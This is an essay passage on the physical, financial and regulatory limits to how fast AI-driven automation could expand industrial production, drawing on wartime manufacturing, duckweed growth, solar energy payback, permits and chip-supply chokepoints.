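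The Second World War provides some evidence of how much organisation can speed up production. American factories made about 12,800 aircraft in 1940 and 96,300 in 1944, so production doubled roughly every 16 months. The first Liberty cargo ships took about eight months to build, and later ones about six weeks. But much of this capacity came from car factories that switched to weapons and from people who had been unemployed. The whole American economy grew by only about three-quarters in those four years. An AI could redirect existing factories in the same way, but only once, and later growth would depend on building new ones.

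Living things copy themselves much faster than any factory. A reader of *The industrial explosion* notes that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days, and imagines biological robots that would build ordinary factories without worldwide supply chains. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, is a fairer comparison because flies eat food that other organisms have made. Some duckweed species double in less than two days using sunlight, water, air and dissolved minerals.

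Duckweed proves that fast replication from simple materials is physically possible, but not that anything can copy itself that fast while also making steel or computer chips. Duckweed also soon covers its pond and runs out of room to grow. A superintelligence designing such organisms would at least get the results of each test in days, instead of the years it would take with chip factories.

Energy also limits how fast production can grow. A solar panel takes roughly a year to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. If panels supplied all the energy for making more panels, their number could not double in less than about eight months (ln 2 × 1 year), however many robots were available. Duckweed can double faster because a thin leaf takes little energy to make. Panels could become thinner too, and Binder argues in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* that cheap, disposable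 infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy.

### Delays a planner could shorten lawfully

Physical processes account for little of the five-year wait for a turbine. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its intended strength, and a silicon wafer takes around three months to go through an advanced chip factory. Builders can already avoid some of this waiting, for example by casting concrete parts elsewhere while others prepare the site. A better planner would find more ways to save time like this, but these would shorten most projects by only weeks or months.

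Lack of money causes longer delays. A manufacturer that doubles its capacity may be left with empty factories if demand falls, as turbine makers were after a boom around 2000. Customers can take on part of this risk through deposits and long contracts, and many already do. The IEA notes that technology companies can no longer pay for all their data centres themselves, so the pace of construction also depends on what investors expect to earn. An AI could lawfully earn money or attract investors with accurate forecasts, though investors would need time to see that the forecasts were accurate.

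Permits are harder for a planner to speed up alone, because officials decide on them and the people affected have a right to object. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the growing number of projects is straining planning and regulatory systems. AI could prepare better applications, help officials study them, and propose projects that are easier to approve. For example, a data centre that agrees to run on batteries during the grid's 50 busiest hours, about 0.6% of the year, may be able to connect without waiting for new power lines. The IEA recommends that grid operators offer faster connections in return for such flexibility.

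Companies can also save time by running equipment before they have permits for it. xAI did this with gas turbines in Memphis, arguing that temporary turbines did not need air pollution permits. Local groups disputed this. The county approved 15 of the turbines in July 2025.

Some safety tests take time without finding anything. ASML expects to save part of its six or seven weeks by testing each machine less without lowering quality. A superintelligence might identify many more unnecessary tests by predicting how machines fail. It would still need to test new designs, because those can fail in ways nobody has seen before.

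Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. If one country banned the robots, another could grow rich by allowing them, and "someone would say yes". Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are less sure. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they judge most of nine objections to explosive growth unlikely to be decisive, but count regulation and physical bottlenecks among the main open questions.

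Binder's argument also assumes that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. That may be true of steelworks and robot factories. But making advanced chips currently requires lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML, so a few governments could delay every other country. A country that wanted to go ahead anyway would have to develop its own machines, which took ASML and its suppliers decades, or find a way to manage with older chips.
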